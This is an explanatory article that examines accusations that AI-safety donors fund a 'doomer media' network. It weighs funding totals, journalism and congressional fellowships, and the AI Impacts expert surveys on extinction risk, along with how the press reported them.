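# Accusations that AI-safety donors fund a "doomer media" network

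## What the accusation claims and what evidence it needs

Some critics of the AI-safety movement say that a few rich donors have paid for much of the fear of AI in the news. They mean fear of existential risk, or extinction risk, which is the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ends its control over its future. They say the money reaches reporters, outlets and the experts reporters quote, so readers mistake one group's opinion for widespread alarm. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, calls this arrangement the "Doomer Industrial Complex". ("Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely.) Sacks holds that a $1 billion campaign manufactured the American public's distrust of AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

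The most careful version of the accusation is that donors shape coverage by choosing whom to fund, without giving secret orders. The conservative writer Alexander Muse makes this case in *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, an essay in the newsletter Amuse on X. He compares the donors to a patron who never tells a painter what to paint but commissions only painters whose work he already loves, until the galleries fill with a single style. Muse calls this "selection power" and distinguishes it from editorial control, which he thinks would leave traces. He says the same donors pay the journalists who describe the problem, the fellows in government offices that write the rules, and the think tanks that both groups cite. When all of them agree, he argues, a reader is hearing "one voice speaking through three microphones". Muse grants that foundations often pay for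 journalism and that this is not sinister in itself, but he is troubled that so few donors fund so many of the speakers.

### The donors and their critics

Most of the donors belong to or are close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes existential risk, reasoning that even a small chance of extinction justifies spending a great deal of money now. The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give mainly through Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to *Media has a blind spot when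 covering the AI panic*, a Freethink essay by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks drew on. The EA Infrastructure Fund makes grants to build up the EA movement.

All four grantmakers have supported the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays fellows in newsrooms, gives reporting grants and publishes *Transformer*. Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026) reported that the center has pledged that sum for AI coverage by the end of 2027. The four sources of money partly overlap, since Open Philanthropy has also funded the Future of Life Institute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

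A donor's total spending on AI safety is a poor guide to how much it spends on media. Open Philanthropy also funds technical research, and in a post about its AI grants in *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog describes public argument as "a small portion of the needed work". The post defends the grantmaker, so it proves little about motives, but anyone who cites a ten-figure sum as media funding has to show which part of it went to media.

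The critics come from at least three camps with different aims. Accelerationists, many of them technologists and investors, want AI developed quickly with few legal restraints. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes their view that some of the feared dangers are science fiction and that companies already balance safety against the race with China. They object to regulation, and to frightening coverage because it makes regulation more likely.

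Scholars of AI ethics study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and labour abuse. They complain that news coverage of extinction crowds out stories about these harms, such as an algorithm wrongly refusing someone welfare. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) makes a similar case about data centres and AI weapons, and adds that tech executives grow rich while the public argues about the apocalypse. Lennard therefore thinks the alarm benefits the people who run the AI industry, whereas accelerationists think it hurts the industry.

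Conservative writers object mainly to partisan donors and hidden funding. In The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, Jordan Schachtel stresses that Moskovitz is among the largest donors to Democratic candidates. He adds that Moskovitz holds a large stake in the AI company Anthropic, which in Schachtel's view wants rules that would keep out competitors. Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026) makes the same complaint about Moskovitz's politics but concedes that worries about AI may still have a basis. Part of this complaint predates the AI debate and extends beyond it. BizPac Review's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar* (2026) quotes conservative watchdogs who object to a different donor in much the same words.

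People do not fit neatly into these camps. Sacks is an investor and served a Republican president. Some people on the left are also suspicious of the EA circle. Josh Marshall, who founded the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo, took up the question there in October 2026 in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*. He observed that the same few movements include both people who build AI and people who warn about it. Still, the camps' complaints call for different answers. Listing all the funders under every article would address the complaint about hidden money, but it would not satisfy an accelerationist who fears the laws that such articles encourage or an ethics scholar who wants other articles.

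### Five claims

"Donors fund a doomer media network" can mean at least five things. From weakest to strongest:

Claim 1, a funding link: a documented payment went from a donor to a person or organisation, directly or through an intermediary.

Claim 2, a selection effect: the funder exerted influence through its choice of whom and what to fund, without instructions about content.

Claim 3, changed coverage: what appeared differs from what would have appeared without the money.

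Claim 4, editorial control: the funder had power to assign, change, approve or block what an outlet published.

Claim 5, coordinated messaging: several speakers agreed, or followed instructions, to say the same thing at the same time.

A hypothetical example helps to separate the accusation's claims. Joan Ferris covers AI for a daily paper, the *Courier*. A foundation worried about AI catastrophe funds a fellowship programme, which pays her $60,000 salary for a year.

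A grant database, the tax filings that charities must publish, or Joan's fellowship contract is enough to establish the first claim about her. But these records have gaps, and filings appear late. The Washington Examiner could not find one donation in a donor's latest filing because that filing stopped at the end of 2023. The foundation's share of the programme's budget also matters, although it does not explain why the programme picked Joan. If the foundation supplies 5% of the budget, it in effect pays $3,000 of her salary, and if it supplies 80%, it pays $48,000.

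To test the second claim, an investigator needs to compare the reporters the programme chose with those it turned down. Suppose 200 reporters applied and ten won places. If the winners had already written about AI catastrophe far more often than rejected applicants whose work was equally good, the programme favoured a viewpoint, whether or not anyone meant it to. If they had not, the second claim fails, regardless of the size of the grants. Muse proposed a smaller test. He applied for a journalism grant and announced that he would take a refusal as a sign that the funder was buying a viewpoint. One refusal would not show that, since such programmes refuse many applicants for ordinary reasons. But he is wrong that selection leaves no evidence. Application forms, scoring sheets and lists of rejected candidates are all evidence, and a funder could publish them with names and identifying details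 removed.

It is easier to show that a funder chose a topic than that it chose a viewpoint, and choosing topics is also more common. *Foundation funding and the boundaries of journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019) drew on 74 interviews with foundations, go-between organisations and journalists in nonprofit international news. Grants there usually grew out of long private conversations in which the two sides looked for "areas of alignment". The study borrows a distinction that fits Joan's case. Allocative autonomy is the power to decide a newsroom's goals and where its resources go, while operational autonomy is journalists' control over day-to-day editorial work. A foundation that pays for an AI reporter but no housing reporter can influence the newsroom's allocation without interfering in its daily editorial work. Downes, a commentator on education and technology, points out that by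 the time anyone invokes editorial independence, the funder has already exercised its influence by picking the fellows.

Whether that influence reaches readers is another matter. The *Courier*'s editor may send Joan to cover zoning fights over data centres. Or she may write about extinction exactly as often as the staff reporter she replaced. The third claim therefore needs a comparison. Suppose that extinction comes up in 4% of the *Courier*'s AI stories in the year before Joan arrives and in 10% in the year after, a rise of six percentage points. At a similar paper with no fellow, the share goes from 5% to 9% over the same two years, a rise of four. Subtracting one rise from the other gives

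(10 − 4) − (9 − 5) = 2 percentage points

as the estimate of what her arrival added, and even this assumes that the two papers would otherwise have moved in step.

The other four points need an explanation that has nothing to do with Joan, and there are several. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, attributes the surge of public attention in 2026 to an AI hacking incident and to resignations by AI researchers. thezvi shares the alarm and so could be expected to prefer this account, but events do affect coverage. Reader demand affects it too. Weiss-Blatt reports in her own essay that a *Guardian* writer found that a piece on AI's worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as its best-case companion. That gives editors a reason to commission more such pieces without any foundation's involvement. Sacks's favourite evidence is polling in which 83% of respondents in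 China, against 39% in the United States, think that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. This comparison can't show the effect of Open Philanthropy's spending, because the two countries differ in a great many other ways.

Research on other kinds of foundation-funded news is more useful for its methods than its findings. Lincoln's *Examining the Journalism Philanthropy Model* (2025) reviewed the literature and found conflicting evidence on journalists' independence and very little on how the money affects content. It suggests comparing how foundation-funded and advertising-funded outlets cover the same subjects, and following newsrooms over time. For *Donor Power and the News* (2017), Scott, Bunce and Wright followed the humanitarian news service IRIN for a year as it moved from United Nations money to a private foundation, combining content analysis with interviews and observation. Their study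 is a good model, but with a single outlet it is hard to separate the new funder's effect from that of everything else that changed. Their later interviews point to what Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) describes as "thematization", in which outlets cover the themes that someone funds and give less room to the rest. If that holds for AI, the most likely effect of Joan's fellowship is more AI stories of every kind, including some about extinction.

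Editorial control requires different evidence, because coverage can shift a long way without anyone giving an order. Suppose a foundation officer calls the *Courier* and asks the editor to cut a paragraph. If the editor refuses and nothing follows, the call was only an attempt at pressure, whereas a clause in Joan's contract letting the foundation approve drafts would be control. The evidence would be contracts, emails, successive drafts, and testimony from editors, ideally former ones. In a case unrelated to AI, Columbia Journalism Review describes a funder's email objecting to a newsletter about Palestinian deaths published by the independent outlet Scalawag, which says it lost $210,000. Punishing an outlet after publication is a weaker form of control than vetoing a draft, but the email is direct evidence of pressure.

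Newsrooms and funders usually answer the fourth claim by pointing to a firewall, a rule that keeps funders out of decisions about coverage. Scott and colleagues found that the foundations in their study generally did not try to steer content. Nieman Reports' *What's Wrong with Philanthro-Journalism?* gives a self-interested reason for this, which is that interference would damage the reputation of the outlets the foundations were supporting. This evidence calls for some caution because funders and grantees both have reason to describe their dealings as clean. Earlier studies that Scott and colleagues review record donors who suggested stories or criticised published ones, though they also found such interference uncommon. A firewall also cannot stop grantees from guessing what a foundation would like. If Joan wants her grant renewed for a second year, she may drop a sceptical piece without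 being asked.

A large donation does not by itself establish control, but critics often move from the first claim to the fourth with a single word. Schachtel writes in The Dossier that no public memo shows orders to reporters, yet he calls Tarbell "controlled by" Moskovitz in a post that Townhall reproduces.

Evidence for the fifth claim, coordination, would be messages from before publication in which the fellows, or someone above them, settled on a line or a date. Suppose Joan and four other fellows, at four other papers, all publish stories about rogue AI on the same Tuesday. They may all be covering a report that a laboratory released that morning and had sent to every AI reporter in the country under embargo. Even proof that the foundation edits Joan's copy would not show that the other four were involved. Five reporters could also agree on a line among themselves without a funder, so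 the ranking of the claims is only rough. Roytburg notes that the hundreds of groups on Weiss-Blatt's map share similar language "but not necessarily coordination". Muse's point about microphones still holds in part, and it needs only the second claim. If one foundation chose five people because they already agreed, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than if they had reached it separately.

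### Outside salaries and the disclosure line

Newsrooms take outside salaries mainly because they are short of money. Lincoln cites a count of about 3,200 local publications in the United States that have closed since 2005, and notes that foundations often pay for investigative work that never covered its own costs. Nonprofit outlets are even more dependent. One of the researchers behind the 74 interviews says in City, University of London's *Foundation funding changes international reporting* that very few of the outlets in the study would survive without foundations. The *Courier* gets a year of Joan's reporting on a major subject without paying for it. Tani wrote in 2025 that editors had found such offers hard to resist, but advised them to think twice about reporters paid by an outside funder with an ideological point of view. Advertisers pay newsrooms too, but Lincoln reports an argument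 that an advertiser mostly wants to sell something to the readers, while a foundation wants the journalism itself to change society.

The usual safeguard is a disclosure line that tells readers who paid. At the foot of Joan's articles it might read: "A fellowship programme pays Joan Ferris's salary." That establishes only half of the first claim. It mentions the programme but omits the foundation behind it, the size of the foundation's share, whether the foundation has a stake in the story, how the programme chose her, and whether anyone outside the *Courier* saw the draft. One scholar in Lincoln's review set a stricter standard: the ultimate source of a subsidy should always be clear to readers. Joan's line doesn't meet it. A better line would name the foundation and, when she quotes another of its grantees, add that the foundation pays them both.

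If the *Courier* prints no disclosure, it has withheld something readers could reasonably want to know. Michael Morris of the conservative Media Research Center told BizPac Review that undisclosed ties can raise questions about independence even at outlets with editorial safeguards. He is right, but answering those questions requires examining the applications, the coverage and the emails.

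## The count of half a billion dollars in extinction-risk funding

David Sacks's $1 billion figure began as a smaller count by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher whose work he drew on. In *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, published on the technology site Techdirt in December 2023, she wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on AI and human extinction since 2014. She combined in one total what others had complained about separately for a year, including a disgraced donor, student clubs and staff in Congress.

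The donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's largest funders until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. He had also promised money to newsrooms. His family foundation pledged $5 million to ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, and had paid about a third of it by the time of the collapse. Vox also had a grant, for a reporting project that it then put on hold. ProPublica's grant is an early example of an effective altruist choosing a topic for a newsroom, but it was for stories about pandemics and biosecurity rather than AI.

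In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist, extended the complaint from one donor to a whole profession, writing in an essay that experts on AI risk are "paid to be doomers". A salary is a good reason to check someone's argument twice, but it does not show whether the belief or the pay came first. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written in 2016 that there was little money or status to be gained from worrying about AI, so people already in the field then can hardly have joined it for the pay. By 2023 the field had a good deal more money, which makes pay a more plausible motive for people who joined later.

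### Student groups and the 5%

Nitasha Tiku wrote in a July 2023 Washington Post report, *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (also run by the Anchorage Daily News), that Open Philanthropy alone had spent "nearly half a billion dollars" on developing "a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI". Her list of what the money funded included think tanks, prizes, research grants, scholarships and YouTube channels, of which only the channels are plainly media. A student organiser could get up to $80,000 a year from Open Philanthropy, plus $14,500 towards health insurance and up to $100,000 for the group's budget. AI-safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half.

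Some of Tiku's evidence shows selection by viewpoint. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's AI-safety group, wrote in his plan for it that "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", though he was a student recruiting for a club. Other evidence points the other way. Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to two Stanford professors, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards, to start a programme on existential risk. Luby came to find the warnings about AI persuasive. Edwards dismissed the funder's main worry in a national newspaper, telling Tiku that an AI takeover was "not happening" and that climate change was the bigger threat.

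Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Tiku that the theoretical risks "were not garnering sufficient attention from others". So the grantmaker was open about wanting more people to work on them.

Aaron Gertler, who worked at Open Philanthropy, replied to the article a day after it appeared, in an Effective Altruism Forum thread titled *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. He accepted half a billion dollars as an accurate figure for Open Philanthropy's "total spending in AI over the last eight years", assuming that work on effective altruism and existential risk is partly about AI. But he said that under 5% of it, which would be less than $25 million, had gone to "student-oriented activities like groups and courses", the focus of the article. That percentage does not include journalism, for which he gave no share.

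He also objected that few organisers received close to the maximum. A group he described as typical spent about $2,800 on food, $1,500 on books, $200 on software and $3,000 on a retreat, for a total of $7,500. Open Philanthropy chose that example, so it may be favourable to the programme, but Open Philanthropy's records are consistent with the upper limit he gave. Its *University Organizer Fellowship* page lists $6,798,374 in grants to student organisers from 2022 to 2024. This total covers only one of several programmes and includes grants to groups devoted to effective altruism in general.

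Tiku and Gertler therefore agreed on the number but disagreed on how to describe it. Gertler's description was more accurate, because the sum covered everything the grantmaker spent on AI, not the cost of a recruitment drive. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) repeated Tiku's description ten months later without Gertler's correction.

### Horizon's fellows in Congress

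In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created in 2022", with nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such staff.

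Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards licensing advanced AI, which she thought would protect the biggest companies from competition. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He thought paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight went further, saying fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest.

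Horizon and Open Philanthropy answered most of these accusations. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Bordelon the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no "active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", even while Horizon's founders were still consulting for it. He argued that licensing would burden the richest companies most, which other experts disputed. Moskovitz pledged to put any return on his investment in Anthropic back into philanthropy. But Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had given for fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's budget came from Open Philanthropy.

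An August 2022 document also casts some doubt on the denial about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy said it was open to applicants who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks" and in the long-run effects of technology, but promised to value "ideological diversity" and not to expect any particular worldview. Both statements can be true, because people can be interested in a subject without holding a particular belief about it. Still, a person who thinks extinction talk is nonsense is less likely to describe it as a shared interest. The document is fair evidence that the programme selected for topic and weaker evidence that it selected for viewpoint. Applications and rejection lists would settle the second point, as they would for Joan Ferris's fellowship.

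Bordelon's account contains little sign that Open Philanthropy controlled the fellows. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said his fellow always worked under senior aides. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking. Both offices had good reason to say so, but nobody produced an instruction from Open Philanthropy to a fellow.

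The most revealing document in the story is an email from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND. In April 2023, the same month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a policy network. He claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the draft was not final and that its rules stop funders from influencing its conclusions. The email shows that someone at a funded institution lobbied privately for a policy, but not that Open Philanthropy asked him to.

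Raji called the network "much more coordinated" than its opponents, which could mean only that it is well funded and its members agree. In another Politico piece, reposted as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an unnamed researcher described lawmakers who came to accept extinction risk because people kept repeating it. The researcher asked for anonymity "to avoid losing funding". That fear gives funders influence even if they never give instructions, though one anonymous source cannot show how common it is.

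The claims grew stronger as others retold the story. Four days after it appeared, Lazzaro (2023) told readers of Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although Bordelon had found many of the fellows' placements on Horizon's own website. Skaggs's complaint that people who deal with a Senate aide ought to know who pays the aide was narrower and easier to defend.

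Critics later applied the argument to newsrooms, as Muse does when he groups fellows in government offices with journalists. In both arrangements, a donor funds a nonprofit, the nonprofit pays a salary, and a host supervises the work. The Washington Examiner notes that the Tarbell Center names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor. But a reporter's work is published under a byline, so outsiders can check whether a newsroom fellow writes more about extinction than other reporters do. They mostly cannot check a Senate fellow's work in the same way, because a fellow can shape a bill without being named on it.

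### What the half billion includes

Weiss-Blatt wrote about media coverage of AI before she wrote about the donors. Her newsletter, AI Panic, opened in September 2023 with articles on how the media frame AI and what they get wrong, according to her *Publications*. She followed these with a two-part series on "The AI Panic Campaign" and, in December, the article that gave the half-billion-dollar total. In her Techdirt piece later that month, she wrote of a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" and an "influence operation".

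Her figures came from effective altruist organisations' websites and two public lists of donations. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within the effective altruism movement. She left out spending on what she called near-term concerns, such as fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market. The Techdirt article gives only a total, without breaking it down by recipient or purpose. Because FTX went bankrupt, a list of announced grants can include money that never arrived, as happened with most of ProPublica's grant.

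Her total of half a billion dollars is about the same as Gertler's, even though hers covers at least four grantmakers and his covers only one, over a slightly shorter period of eight years. Both figures are round. The most likely explanation is that they count different things, since Gertler's includes some general work on effective altruism that a stricter list would drop. Readers who see "half a billion" in two places may wrongly take the second as confirmation of the first.

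The individual grants that Bordelon and Open Philanthropy have made public give some idea of where the money went. The table compares them with a total of $500 million.

| Recipient | Sum and date | Share of $500 million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $97 million, 2019 and 2021 | 19.4% | Technology policy research |
| OpenAI | $30 million, 2017 | 6.0% | Work on AI safety |
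| Student organisers | $6.8 million, 2022–2024 | 1.4% | Pay and support for group leaders |
| RAND | $5.5 million, 2023 | 1.1% | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million, 2022 | 1.0% | General support |
| Horizon | About $3 million, 2022 | 0.6% | Fellows' salaries |
| Tarbell Center | $999,000 (as reported), 2023 | 0.2% | Journalism fellowships |

These grants add up to about $148 million, or 30% of the total, so the table doesn't show the full split. A quarter of the half a billion dollars went to a single think tank and to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Levine described the OpenAI grant as support for safety work. CSET's grants are hard to classify as extinction-risk funding, because its spokeswoman told Bordelon that it chose its own research and that some of its researchers stress the harms AI already does. If Weiss-Blatt's total includes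 CSET's grants in full, it includes some work that she meant to leave out.

For journalism, the relevant row is the last one. The share is

$999,000 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.2%

or about one dollar in every 500. That is the Tarbell Center's first grant only, and other money may have reached the media by other routes, such as Tiku's YouTube channels. But it is a long way from half a billion.

The total then doubled, mostly through one gift. In a post on X preserved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that her $500 million had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Another summary, which totaled $883 million, also omitted it. Adding the gift to her own figure gives $1.165 billion, of which the gift makes up 57%. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, donated it in a joke currency called Shiba Inu. In December 2023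 Weiss-Blatt had named Elon Musk as the source of nearly 90% of the institute's funds. By May 2024 she and her colleagues had corrected this, describing Musk as the main funder only until 2021.

It is reasonable to include Buterin's gift in a list of donations, but misleading to include it in a list of spending, because the institute does not spend a gift immediately. Adding the gift to the institute's own grants, such as its support for the Tarbell Center, can also count the same money twice.

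By November 2025, Fortune (2025) was reporting her total as more than $1 billion for "efforts to study or mitigate" existential risk. Sacks described this research money as funding for a campaign.

Newer totals are larger and more loosely defined. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a Bull Moose Project report, which says that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion. According to the same article, $611 million went to political candidates, groups that hide their donors and AI-safety organisations. That is about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, and it still combines election spending with AI-safety funding. The blogger called the article deceptive, which seems fair.

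### From the total to the news

A total for the whole field is good evidence that a few donors funded much of it, and Weiss-Blatt was right that readers seldom heard this in 2023. The total does not show how many articles the money paid for.

The tiny share for journalism also doesn't prove that the donors had little effect on it, because reporters cost much less than think tanks. At Joan's salary of $60,000, a grant of $999,000 would pay for more than 16 years of full-time reporting, and a small paper might have no other AI reporter. A critic who wants to show influence over the news would do better to trace the one million dollars for journalism than to cite the half billion.

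Donors can also affect the news by funding people whom reporters quote. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million and organised the extinction statement of May 2023, which made headlines around the world. CSET received nearly 19 times as much, but people who complain about frightening headlines are far less likely to mention it. If the critics are right that grantees influence coverage, that influence depends much more on what a grantee does than on the size of its grant.

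The timing is a problem for the simplest version of the accusation, that donors manufactured the coverage of extinction risk. By Weiss-Blatt's own count, donors had been funding this work since 2014, yet she dates the surge in coverage to 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Eight years of grants had produced no comparable surge. A critic can reply that the grants built up a supply of trained, quotable people who were ready when reporters came looking. That is plausible, and it fits Karnofsky's plan to bring young people into the field. On this account, though, the donors prepared for the surge and ChatGPT triggered it.

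Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors also attribute alarming coverage of AI to shrinking newsrooms and to pack journalism, in which outlets copy one another's stories. They blame the companies too. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that the worst case is "lights out for all of us", they take it partly as advertising for a powerful product. Readers also play a part. Ian Hogarth's warning about "God-like AI" was the most read story on the Financial Times website that day. Their examples of extreme rhetoric include Peggy Noonan, a Wall Street Journal columnist who wanted AI development to stop for years, and they name no AI-safety donor behind her. Journalists whom Weiss-Blatt interviewed for her Freethink essay gave other explanations, including a lifetime of films about killer robots. Donors may still share responsibility for the coverage, but the total they spent doesn't show how much of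 it is due to them rather than to these other causes.

Her claim of an "influence operation" is stronger when applied to government. In Techdirt she cites Rishi Sunak's AI agenda in Britain and Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Politico's reporting on Horizon adds a third example. Even lukeprog, who defends the grantmaker, lends the claim some support by crediting most progress on worst-case AI risks, including American export controls on chips, to dozens of people working for years "mostly behind-the-scenes". If that is accurate, the donors got their best results from work that reporters rarely see.

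In the Freethink essay, Weiss-Blatt asks reporters to find out who funds the work of anyone who warns of runaway AI. Dan Hendrycks, for example, directs the Center for AI Safety, whose main funder in 2023 was Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had given the center $5.2 million in 2022.

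## The expert survey and open letters behind the extinction headlines

In 2023, reporters who wanted to show that AI researchers feared human extinction could quote a survey figure or an open letter. The figures usually came from AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, that surveys machine-learning researchers. The letters were the Future of Life Institute's March call for a pause in AI development and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in May. Critics say that donors supplied all this material. They are largely right about the money, but some of the opinions predate the grants, and newspapers sometimes overstated the survey results.

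### Who paid for the survey

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy has given AI Impacts grants, but tracing who paid for each survey is harder. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ends with thanks to FTX's Future Fund for encouraging the project, though the fund never paid for it because FTX went bankrupt.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, thank Jaan Tallinn, Mike Levine and Dan Hendrycks for help with the 2023 survey. They also thank Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The same paragraph also names the forecaster Nate Silver and dozens of other people, so it shows personal connections but doesn't identify who funded the survey.

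In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace responds to the suspicion that she wants to please funders. She writes that money for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to flatter anyone. Much of the survey money went to respondents, at $50 each, to recruit people who would otherwise have ignored the email. She puts these payments at about $100,000, which is 0.02% of the half billion dollars that Weiss-Blatt counted. She argues that it would be odd to spend that much on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please a donor.

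Grace's reply answers the charge of rigging well, but not the milder charge of selection. If a survey with questions about extinction is easy to fund, that is probably because donors want to know, or want others to know, what researchers think about extinction. Grace also doesn't name the funders, and a suspicious reader would ask for the names first.

### What the researchers answered

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. It got 738 replies, some partial, a 17% response rate. In 2023 Grace and colleagues widened the pool to five conferences and a journal. They reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, or 15%.

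The researchers put most questions only to random subsets of the respondents so that they could include more questions. Three questions were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general question was how likely future AI advances were to cause this. The control question was how likely it was to result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year question, new in 2023, was the general question with a hundred-year deadline.

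Nearly all respondents were also asked to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities adding up to 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | 2022: answers | 2022: mean | 2022: median | 2023: answers | 2023: mean | 2023: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
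| General | 149 | 15.7% | 5% | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Control | 162 | 20.5% | 10% | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Hundred-year | not asked | – | – | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Long-run, "extremely bad" | 559 | 14% | 5% | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%, close to the results for the general question. Answers to the long-run question in 2022 varied widely, with 48% of respondents giving the worst outcome at least a 10% chance and 25% giving it no chance.

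The control question has a strange result. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than that of extinction from AI in general. Yet the median was twice as high. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that this might be noise, since different people had answered the two questions, or that a more specific story might have seemed more likely. With the larger samples of 2023, noise became a poor explanation. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, is

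√(26² ÷ 661 + 23² ÷ 1,321) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

A gap 2.7 times its standard error would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the wording probably affected the answers. The 10% figure comes from the wording that produced the highest number.

Researchers did not become noticeably more worried in the year of the extinction headlines. Their answers to the general and control questions hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. On the long-run question, the mean probability they gave the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%, returning to its 2016 level.

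### From 81 answers to half a profession

AI Impacts published both medians in August 2022. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the control figure was "weirdly more" than the general one. A reader of that post would have known that the two numbers didn't fit together.

In March 2023 Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, quoted the control question in full and correctly gave its median as 10%, but left out the 5%. Later that month, in the same newspaper, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote that the survey had covered over 700 people and that half of those surveyed gave a chance of 10% or more. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane that half its engineers thought had a 10% chance of crashing.

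A median of 10% means that at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more, so it was sound to restate it that way. But only 162 people answered the control question, so half was 81 people. The figure of over 700 counted everyone who answered any part of the survey. Retellings often changed "half of those surveyed" to "half of AI researchers", which ignored the 83% who never replied. Many versions also left out the words about disempowerment.

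The claim was still closer to the truth than this history suggests. On the long-run question, 48% of 559 people, or about 268, had given at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Harari and his co-authors could have based almost the same sentence on that result, which came from a sample more than three times as large as the one they used. The general question, which asked most directly about AI and extinction, had a median of 5% and would not have supported their sentence.

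Some critics of the survey mistakenly complain that only a handful of people answered the question about extinction. Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that the survey software never showed the question to the others, so they did not skip it. A random subset of 162 gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way for a share near one half. That is rough but usable, and the 2023 survey produced the same two medians from much larger groups.

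Errors also appeared outside newspapers. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) attributes the 5% median on the long-run question to "738 AI experts", although only 559 people answered it. TIME's short profile *Katja Grace* states that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise AI safety research, but only 70% of them thought it deserved a higher priority. Grace and her co-authors were also careless. They write in their abstract that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave "at least" a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, but later, when discussing the extinction questions, they write "greater than 10%" instead. The difference matters because people like round numbers, and many must have answered exactly 10%.

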